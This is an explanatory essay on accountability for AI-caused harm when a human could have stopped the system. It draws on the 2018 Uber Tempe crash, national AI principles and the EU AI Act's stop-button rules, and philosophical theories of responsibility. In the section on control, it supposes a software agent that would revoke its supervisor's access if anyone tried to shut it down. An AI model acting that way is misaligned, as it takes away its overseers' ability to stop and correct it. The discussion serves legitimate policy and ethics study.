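# Who should answer for AI-caused harm when a person could have stopped the system

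## What it means to answer for a system someone could have stopped

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a human supervisor who can stop them. A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car, a doctor checks a diagnostic program's output, and an engineer can cut off a software agent's access. When such a system causes harm, lawyers, regulators and philosophers disagree about who should answer for the harm: the person who could have stopped the system, the organisation that used it, the company that built it, or no one in particular. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The case has an unusually full public record and shows why it is hard to decide who should answer.

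### The crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's sensor logs and a video of the driver.

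| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; no predicted path crosses the car's | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
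| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car strikes Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg for five seconds, but this didn't help because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although its own drivers routinely encountered them.

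Uber had also chosen to limit what the car would do by itself in an emergency. The system waited one second before braking, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it gave the driver no warning during that second. Uber capped the system's braking at about 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. If braking within that limit could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact and left that to the driver.

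Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but Uber switched them off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result look better, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also suggested that Volvo's system would have helped.

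The cabin video shows Vasquez looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In both accounts, she was looking away from the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or lessened the impact.

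### What followed for Uber and for the driver

The civil side ended in eleven days with a settlement between Uber and Herzberg's daughter and husband (Woodall, 2018, *Uber reaches settlement with family of autonomous vehicle victim*). The family's lawyer did not reveal the terms, and Uber declined to comment (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*).

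The criminal proceedings took more than five years. The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) observed. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night.

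Maricopa prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. It also made her responsible for restitution of the victims' economic losses but did not set an amount.

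At the hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, replied that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee. 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* quotes Morrison as saying, "There's responsibility involving everybody here," and reports that he named the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg.

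### Cause, responsibility, accountability and liability

Morrison's "responsibility" could mean any of four things, and the parties in Tempe come out differently on each.

Something causes a harm if it makes a difference to whether the harm happens, and in this sense the Tempe crash had many causes. An attentive driver, working Volvo brakes or a different braking rule might each have saved Herzberg, and so might walking to the crosswalk 380 feet north. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019), but that does not settle who should have avoided it. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB expressly states that it investigates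 to prevent future accidents and does not assign fault, so its ranking of causes is not a verdict on blame. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

Helping to cause a harm does not by itself make someone morally responsible for it. For blame to be fair, the person must ordinarily have had some knowledge of the danger and some control over it. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, and she chose where to look. But she had also completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. Uber, for its part, had good reason to expect that a driver might use her phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of its safety drivers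 breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine of them, yet its managers still rarely looked at the cabin video.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to accept consequences for it, in court or elsewhere. Uber answered to the NTSB, which received its data and questioned its staff, and to Arizona's governor, who suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash. The company kept its test cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. When it resumed testing, it put a second employee back in each car and left Volvo's braking switched on. Polk gave the public no explanation of why Uber was not criminally liable.

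Liability is narrower: a legal duty to pay compensation or to bear a penalty. Vasquez became criminally liable through her plea. Uber settled, so no court ever ruled on whether it owed the family anything. Had the case gone to trial, the likely question would have been negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sets out a test that American courts often use, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if

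B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Applied to Tempe, the formula plausibly catches more than one party. Looking at the road would have cost Vasquez almost nothing. Uber already had cameras in the cabin, so checking the video would have cost it only staff time. Htin doubts that the formula works so smoothly for AI in general, because with an opaque system nobody can say what a reasonable precaution would have been. And where several parties fail the test, a court still faces apportionment, the division of the loss according to their shares of fault.

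### Who held which role

Four roles recur in disputes of this kind. The developer builds the AI model or system. The deployer puts it to use for its own purposes. The operator runs it from day to day and is sometimes the deployer's contractor. The supervisor is the human with the authority and means to stop the system while it is running.

In the Tempe crash, one company held three of the four roles. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group developed the driving system and installed it in a Volvo. The group deployed the system on public roads to gather data for improving it, and operated it through a local centre with 40 cars and 254 safety drivers. Vasquez, the safety driver, was the supervisor. (The NTSB calls safety drivers "operators" and their managers "supervisors".) Of these parties, only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human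 gets the blame* (2019) discusses the crash alongside the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Tempe is an easy case in one respect. Uber developed, deployed and operated the system, so no separate supplier and customer could blame each other for misuse or a hidden flaw. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the developer and deployer are different organizations, and Htin would give each its own duties. The hospital would have to design the supervisor's job around what people can really do, and the developer would have to show that the system is robust and open to oversight.

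AI agents, which plan and take actions over several steps with little human input, are even harder to fit into this scheme. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits one assignment among thousands of subagents, leaving no human able to easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Weinstock and two colleagues propose sorting AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. They consider a self-driving car dangerous, but it has an accountable owner; they worry more about dangerous systems that don't.

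### Three ways of being able to stop a system

Supervisors can stop a system in different ways, and what separates them is the effect of doing nothing.

Some systems wait at each step until a supervisor approves it. If the supervisor does nothing, the system stays halted, so harm can follow only if someone gave approval. Htin cites a California bill that would require human approval before an AI system acts in critical infrastructure.

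Others watch the system run, and it continues unless they intervene. Vasquez had this role. Under Uber's procedures, she had to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to act on a danger she was supposed to spot herself.

A supervisor on call does other things until an alarm goes off or a colleague asks for help. If that never happens, or happens too late, the supervisor may have done nothing wrong.

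A single job can mix these positions, as Vasquez's did. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The alert before the impact came only 0.2 seconds ahead of it, so the emergency design could not work as an on-call arrangement. It could work only if the driver was already watching, which became less likely the better the system drove.

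### Four conditions for blaming the supervisor

Whether a person should answer for the harm depends on more than having a stop control within reach. Htin criticizes current law for requiring a human overseer to be present without ensuring that the overseer is able to oversee. That ability can be broken into four conditions: the overseer knew or should have known of the danger, had time to act, had a working means of stopping the system, and had the authority to use it.

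"Should have known" matters because Vasquez did not know. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Four days after the crash, at the same hour, a police officer driving the same car towards the site could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for the colleague, which made her easier to spot. The NTSB acknowledged that even an attentive driver, coming out of a curve, might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and Herzberg was in plain view.

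Whether Vasquez had time to stop the car depends on when we start counting. A driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening would have stopped short of Herzberg. Vasquez had only about one second after she looked up, which was too little. Counting from when she looked up would excuse any supervisor who looked away for long enough, so it is fairer to count from when a supervisor doing the job properly would have seen the danger. But this standard assumes that a person can do the job properly for hours, and according to the NTSB, humans are very poor at monitoring automation for its failures.

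Braking, steering, accelerating or using a red knob on the console would have disengaged the system at once, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The brake was the most important control because it would also have slowed the car.

Vasquez also had the authority and the duty to stop the car, because Uber's procedures required its drivers to take over to avoid a collision. But she could not reverse Uber's decision, five months earlier, to cut the crew from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Nor could she turn Volvo's emergency braking back on while Uber's system was driving. On the NTSB's evidence she meets all four conditions, which makes Tempe a strong case for blaming a supervisor, but that does not clear Uber, which had left her as the last safeguard.

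## What national AI principles say about the person who can halt a system

Rafaela Vasquez had a working brake and a duty to use it, and she alone faced a criminal charge after the Tempe crash. Governments had begun to publish principles for AI before the crash and have published many more since. These principles often require that someone be accountable for what an AI system does and that people be able to stop it. Hardly any national text takes the natural step of combining the two requirements, which would make whoever can stop a system answerable for failing to do so.

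The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of example principles, compiled in Australia, covers fifteen national and international sets. Thirteen have a heading that mentions accountability and six have one that mentions human oversight, but only the Australian and New Zealand sets combine the two. No heading mentions stopping a system. Drafters tend to put that power under safety, as the OECD did, so a fair comparison has to use the text under the headings.

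### The OECD principles

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it the next month, and Brazil's national AI strategy repeats its headings almost unchanged. Under the Recommendation, "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their roles and the context. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in a system's life, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. Uber and Vasquez would both have been AI actors by that definition, and the principle gives no way to rank their accountability.

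Under the accountability principle, AI actors should also manage risk at each phase of a system's life "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act". The phrase "ability to act" limits how much risk management the OECD expects of each actor. It does not tie accountability to the power to intervene, since the sentence on who is accountable does not include it. The phrase entered the principle only in 2024, when the OECD moved its text on risk management there.

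Since 2024 the OECD has recommended, under its safety principle, mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Its summary of the 2024 changes says this should happen "by human interaction", but the principle itself omits those words, so an automatic cut-off would satisfy it. If a person is supposed to act, the principle does not identify who.

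The OECD's explanatory page *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* says accountable parties should show, for instance through documents or audits, that they kept a system working properly. It treats the legal consequences of "actions or inaction" as a matter of liability. Leaving a stop control unused is clearly inaction, and the principles leave its legal consequences to national law.

### Stop controls with no one assigned to use them

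China's ethical norms of September 2021 contain the broadest right to stop a system. A state expert committee issued them for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the English version in the AI policy archive AGORA, gives humans the right "to suspend the operation of AI systems at any time". The next norm makes human beings "the ultimate liable subjects".

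Translators differ on both points. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "terminate" instead of "suspend" and "ultimately responsible entities" instead of "liable subjects". The Chinese verb, 中止, is closer to "suspend". The noun, 责任, covers responsibility in general as well as legal liability, so "liable" is stronger than the original requires.

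Both norms apply to humans in general, so even together they do not make the person who holds the stop control answer for the harm. The second places responsibility on humans rather than the machine, but does not specify whether that means the developer, the supplier or the user. The norms for particular groups do not settle this either. Suppliers are expected to monitor their systems, prepare plans for emergencies and compensation, and be ready to help others intervene. Users are expected to learn the skills they need for operation and emergency response. Neither group has a stated duty to stop a system that is doing harm.

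Japan had addressed the same power four years earlier, in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), which it offered as a basis for talks at the G7 and the OECD. Under the draft's principle of "controllability", developers should pay attention to whether supervision works and whether countermeasures, such as shutting a system down or cutting it off from networks, are effective. The draft allows "humans or other trustworthy AI systems" to carry out both, so a system could be stopped without a person. Accountability is a separate principle, also addressed to developers. The legal scholar Kozuka's analysis of the draft, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, includes a section titled "The Absence of Legal and Liability Issues".

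South Korea's 2020 national AI ethics standards come closer to addressing the ordinary supervisor. They call for a function that lets users control a system when it makes an obvious error or causes obvious harm. They also call for a clear division of responsibility among designers, developers, service providers and users, but leave it to others to define.

The US Defense Department's AI principles, also from 2020, make the same separation between the ability to halt a system and responsibility for it, but within a single organisation. Under the "governable" principle, the department should be able "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Under the "responsible" principle, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. A chain of command makes it easier to find out who was on duty, but the principles do not assign responsibility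 for failing to deactivate a system to any particular post.

### Duties that fall on organisations

Other texts are more specific about who does what, and they assign most of the duties to companies. Japan's main guidance for business is the *AI Guidelines for Business*, published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). It sorts companies into AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. The latest version, 1.2, appeared on 31 March 2026, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japanese AI law from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

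In *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), Japan's MIC and METI outlined planned additions on AI agents and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act on their surroundings. Under the plan, providers should build in a mechanism for human judgement because these systems run by themselves. Business users should apply that judgement where an output could cause serious harm, and should regularly check the record of what an agent has done. The outline sets no consequences for providers or business users that fail to do this.

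Under ordinary Japanese law, an AI agent has no legal standing of its own, so liability for its acts must fall on a person or company involved, such as the developer, provider or user, as the digital-economy foundation JIPDEC (2026) explains. This doesn't settle which of them is liable. In *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表*, a note to their law firm's clients, Shirane and Yasuda (2026) summarise METI's guidance on civil liability. The guidance separates AI that assists people from AI that people rely on in place of their own work. Its example of the second type is software that inspects products by their appearance. It treats the liability of the inspection contractor and that of the software's developer, both businesses, under separate headings, but has no heading for the worker beside the conveyor belt.

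South Korea turned similar expectations into law with its AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. A guideline on the act, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, covers the duties of businesses that handle "high-impact" AI, broadly AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These businesses must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep safety records, and have people manage and supervise the system. The list includes no separate duty for the employee who does the supervising.

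Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles come closer to joining oversight with accountability, since one principle covers both. It says that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes", and that human oversight should be possible. Someone who runs a system from day to day could be among those people, but the part on oversight is only about making it available and attaches no consequence to an overseer's failure to act. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also favour human oversight. They would assign accountability according to a party's function, the risk of harm and the diligence expected. This test could in theory reach a supervisor, since watching a system is a function, but the guidelines concentrate on developers and deployers.

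China issued three more documents in the spring of 2026, all more concrete than the 2021 norms. On 3 April, ten government bodies issued rules on the ethical review of AI research and development. According to the translation in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reviewers must check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a system's basic operation and whether its logs make its workings traceable. The review committee can suspend or end a project if the risks change, but it does so at follow-up reviews that may be a year apart, so this power is of little use to someone watching a system go wrong.

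Three agencies issued the second document, which concerns AI agents, on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may take alone. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates it as saying that the user keeps "the ultimate decision-making authority" over the agent's autonomous actions. The agencies want platform rules and user agreements to define each side's rights and responsibilities. Companies usually write those agreements, so the user's authority does not by itself settle who should answer for the result.

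The third is a set of ethics-safety guidelines from the national cybersecurity standards committee, dated 19 May. SESEC, a European standards project in China, translated them in *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). In this translation, the guidelines state that humans should remain in control and that service providers should set up ways to intervene in an emergency. They also state that users should use applications rationally, obey the law and protect themselves.

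### Singapore's framework

Of the national texts compared here, only Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) expressly makes the overseer accountable. Under the framework, both the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it are accountable for what the agent does. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026.

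Under this wording, an organisation remains accountable even if it appoints a supervisor, and the supervisor cannot claim that only the employer is accountable. The wording does not divide accountability between them. In IMDA's example of how an organisation might share out responsibilities, leaders set goals and limits, product teams build and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. The example does not make anyone responsible for stopping an agent that is causing harm.

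A case study from the professional services firm PwC is more precise. PwC's Singapore office uses three AI agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the application and for ensuring suitable human oversight, while the people who use the drafts must check and approve them. If a bad draft were approved, PwC could ask whether the owner had failed to set up a sensible check or the reviewer had skipped it. Report drafting is an easy case, though, because a draft has no effect until the reviewer approves it.

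IMDA relies mainly on checkpoints, where an agent must wait for human approval, and suggests ways to measure whether reviewers take them seriously. It accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". A supervisor may therefore be accountable for actions that IMDA does not expect anyone to have watched. IMDA also says that each agent's identity should be traceable to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone can be held accountable. If it leads to another agent, an investigator has to keep going up the chain to find a person.

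Organisations that buy agents from outside suppliers should use their contracts to settle who has which obligations. If gaps remain, they should reconsider whether the deployment fits their tolerance for risk. In practice, the deployer is left with any obligations that its contracts don't assign to someone else.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets out the stop control and the supervisor's position in more detail than any of the national principles. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and AI used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

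Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, disregard, or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm.

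Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

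Neither article puts a duty on the overseer personally. Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applicants, and the employee assigned to watch it sees it rejecting women and does nothing. The employee has not breached Article 14 or 26. The employer may have, if it chose someone without training, withheld the authority to intervene or carried on after it had reason to suspend the system. So the Act does attach consequences to an unused stop, but they fall on the organisation. (A self-employed professional who uses such a system alone is both deployer and overseer, and has the deployer's duties.)

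The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these rules, once they apply, will suit AI agents, because the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems designed to run largely without humans. A stop button helps only if someone understands what the system is doing and recognises the danger soon enough to press it. They open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. An improved version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a games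 console and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial, but the losses built up over many decisions, and an overseer reviewing each decision separately might have seen no obvious moment to stop the system.

Articles 14 and 26 also apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent may not be one. But Article 14 is more flexible than the criticism suggests. It requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider might combine a stop control with checkpoints and automatic limits instead of relying on constant watching. Nobody knows whether regulators will accept that, because no company has yet had to comply.

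### How often the texts connect the two

The table compares the main texts. "Open" means that the text does not settle who answers for the harm if a person could have stopped the system but did not.

| Text | Named as accountable or responsible | Power to stop or control | Who answers if it goes unused | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | "AI actors", by role | Override, repair or decommission | Open | Advisory |
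| China, ethical norms (2021) | Humans in general | Suspend at any time | Open | Advisory |
| China, policy on agents (2026) | Left to platform rules and user agreements | User has the final decision | Open | Policy guidance |
| Japan, draft R&D guidelines (2017) | Developers | Shutdown or network cut-off, by humans or AI | Open | Advisory |
| Japan, business guidelines (version 1.2, 2026) | Developers, providers and business users, by role | Mechanism for human judgement | Open | Advisory |
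| South Korea, ethics standards (2020) | Designers, developers, providers and users, in shares still to be settled | User control after an obvious error | Open | Advisory |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Businesses | Human supervision of high-impact AI | The business, if it failed to arrange supervision | Binding |
| Australia, ethics principles | People responsible for each phase | Human oversight | Open | Advisory |
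| India, governance guidelines (2025) | Parties by function, risk and diligence | Human oversight | Open | Advisory |
| US Defense Department (2020) | Its personnel | Disengage or deactivate | Open | Internal policy |
| Singapore, agent framework (version 1.5, 2026) | Deploying organisations and human overseers | Approval at checkpoints | Both, in unstated shares | Advisory |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers and deployers | Stop button or similar procedure | The deployer, if it had reason to suspend use | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

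Six of these texts expressly call for a way to halt, override or take control of a running system: the OECD principles, China's 2021 norms, Japan's 2017 draft, South Korea's ethics standards, the Defense Department's principles and the EU AI Act. Of the six, only the EU AI Act specifies who answers if nobody uses it, and it holds the deployer accountable.

Most of the texts are only advisory. CSET notes that China's 2021 norms include no means of enforcement or punishments. Japan's business guidelines are not binding either, and according to One Asia Lawyers, the country's AI Act has no penalties and only one article that in substance addresses companies. OECD recommendations are political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

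Advisory guidelines can still matter in court. The law firm Kitahama Partners' *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026) describes Japan's guidelines as increasingly a de facto standard, and a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care could plausibly look to such a standard. A company that provided no stop control would then look careless. The guidelines would help the judge much less in assessing a supervisor who had a stop control and did not use it, because they contain little about that person's duties to others.

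General principles may not address this partly because they have to cover chatbots as well as weapons, and the supervisor's job differs too much between them for a single rule. Legislators dealing with one technology have been able to go further. Germany, for example, required driverless cars to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely.

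## The view that the person able to stop the system should answer

Germany's rule puts into law a view many people hold by instinct, that whoever sees a system doing harm and can stop it must do so or answer for the result. Defenders of this view claim only that the power to stop a harm brings some responsibility for it, so they can accept that the employer and the developer are responsible too.

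### Why the power to stop a harm might bring responsibility

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning and could pull the child out, suffering nothing worse than muddy clothes. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk on, although the passer-by did not put the child in the water. A supervisor might likewise watch a warehouse robot push against a trapped colleague and not press the stop button. Pressing it would require even less sacrifice than wading into a pond, and the supervisor, unlike the passer-by, has agreed to keep watch.

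That agreement matters in law. English and American courts don't generally punish strangers for failing to rescue someone, but they do punish people who had a duty to act, and a job can create that duty. In the English case *R v Pittwood* (1902), a gatekeeper left a level-crossing gate open, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. Pittwood argued that he owed a duty only to his employer. The judge disagreed, and the jury convicted him of manslaughter. He resembles a modern supervisor fairly closely, as a junior employee with one safety device to operate, but his task was easier than most supervisors' because he didn't have to work out whether anything had gone wrong.

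Defenders also argue that a named person has a reason to stay alert. Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) gives this some support. Students heard, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others could hear it. Naming one supervisor should keep people from waiting for someone else to act. But the students faced no penalty, so the experiment is better evidence for naming a person than for punishing one. The students had also all heard the seizure, while a supervisor may never notice the problem.

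Victims and the public also need an explanation. Sensor logs can show what a machine did and when, but only the supervisor can explain why they did not step in. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Answering for Crime* (2007), distinguishes having to answer for something from being liable to blame or punishment for it. A supervisor who has to answer may still have a good excuse, such as an alarm that failed to sound. This distinction makes the view easier to accept, because it commits defenders of the view only to questioning the supervisor, not to finding them at fault. The supervisor's explanation will be incomplete, however, since someone watching a screen usually can't explain why the software went wrong.

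The argument from the pond is strongest when the supervisor knows about the harm. The safety driver in the Tempe crash did not know that a pedestrian was ahead. To hold her responsible, defenders have to argue that she was responsible for not knowing, which requires a theory of control over omissions.

### Control, and a rescue that would have failed

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer such a theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They begin with a learner driver, Sally, in a car with dual controls. Sally steers right and her instructor lets her. If she had tried to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. Sally therefore lacks "regulative control", the power to bring about either outcome. But she has "guidance control", because she steered right for her own reasons and without interference. Fischer and Ravizza argue that moral responsibility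 requires guidance control rather than regulative control.

A person has guidance control over their behaviour if it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. They must be able to recognise, in a pattern that makes sense, good reasons for acting differently, and be able to act on at least some of them. A supervisor who sees an alarm and decides to finish a game first has guidance control, but one who has fainted does not.

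Someone who has dozed off can't respond to reasons either, but Fischer and Ravizza look for an earlier choice, as people do with a driver who was too drunk to steer when they crashed. A supervisor who stayed up all night before a shift, or picked up a phone during it, made such a choice. It's much less clear that someone whose attention fades after hours of uneventful watching made one.

Responsibility for an outcome also requires the right connection between the person's behaviour and events in the world. In Fischer and Ravizza's "Sharks" case, John sees a child drowning off a beach. He believes he could easily save the child but can't be bothered, and walks on. Unknown to him, sharks in the water between them would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that John is responsible for failing to try to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

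A supervisor with a broken stop control is in John's position. Suppose the warehouse robot's stop button has a severed cable, unnoticed by anyone, and the supervisor chooses not to press it. The colleague would have been hurt anyway, so on this account the supervisor is not responsible for failing to prevent the injury, but is still responsible for not pressing the button. An employer could fairly dismiss someone for that. A supervisor who pressed it at once, without effect, would have done nothing wrong.

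The verdict could change if the supervisor could also have cut the power at the wall, because the injury would then have been avoidable. It could also change if the supervisor's job included testing the button each morning, because the failure to test it may have led to the injury. If neither is true, investigators have to look at whoever should have found the severed cable. They therefore need to test the stop control before anyone blames the person who didn't use it.

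In a variant of "Sharks" that is harder to apply, the sharks are in a pen, and someone would release them only if John dived in. Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, which sets aside interventions that never happened, John is responsible for failing to save the child, although his chance of succeeding was no better than before. The equivalent would be a software agent that leaves its supervisor's access intact but would revoke it on any attempt to shut the agent down. A supervisor who made no attempt would be responsible for the harm under this test, while one whose access the agent had already revoked would not. That is hard to accept, because neither could have stopped the agent. It seems fairer to blame both only for not trying.

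### Command responsibility

Criminal law has its own rules for people who fail to stop others from doing harm. The most developed is command responsibility, which Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies to military commanders and to civilian superiors. Prosecutors have to prove the following:

- **A crime by subordinates.** People under the superior's effective authority and control committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime.
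- **A connection.** The crime was a result of the superior's failure to exercise proper control over them.
- **Knowledge.** A military commander knew of the crimes or should have known, given the circumstances. A civilian superior knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.
- **Scope.** For civilians only, the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.
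- **Failure to act.** The superior did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

The Court's best-known case on Article 28 was decided on the last of these. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, had sent troops to the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and pillaged. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly considered how little a remote commander could do about troops in a foreign country. The Court had to consider which measures were practical from where he was, as well as his formal authority.

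Article 28 cannot apply directly to an employee watching an AI system on a screen, because its first element requires human subordinates who commit crimes. It is still useful as an analogy. The employee may have effective control in one narrow sense, because the system halts on command. As a civilian, he or she would answer for ignoring a clear warning but not for missing one buried among hundreds of false alarms. If the stop control were broken, "measures within his or her power" would still include phoning a manager.

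The analogy fits the manager better than the employee on duty. Managers have human subordinates, receive reports from several shifts and can change how a team works. A manager who knew that night staff routinely ignored alarms but did nothing would look much more like the superior in Article 28.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American law goes further in one respect, because it can punish people for failing to stop violations they did not know about. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and wrote to Park about it. When they returned in March 1972, they still found evidence of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty to breaking federal food law. Park went to trial, arguing that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the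 court fined him $250.

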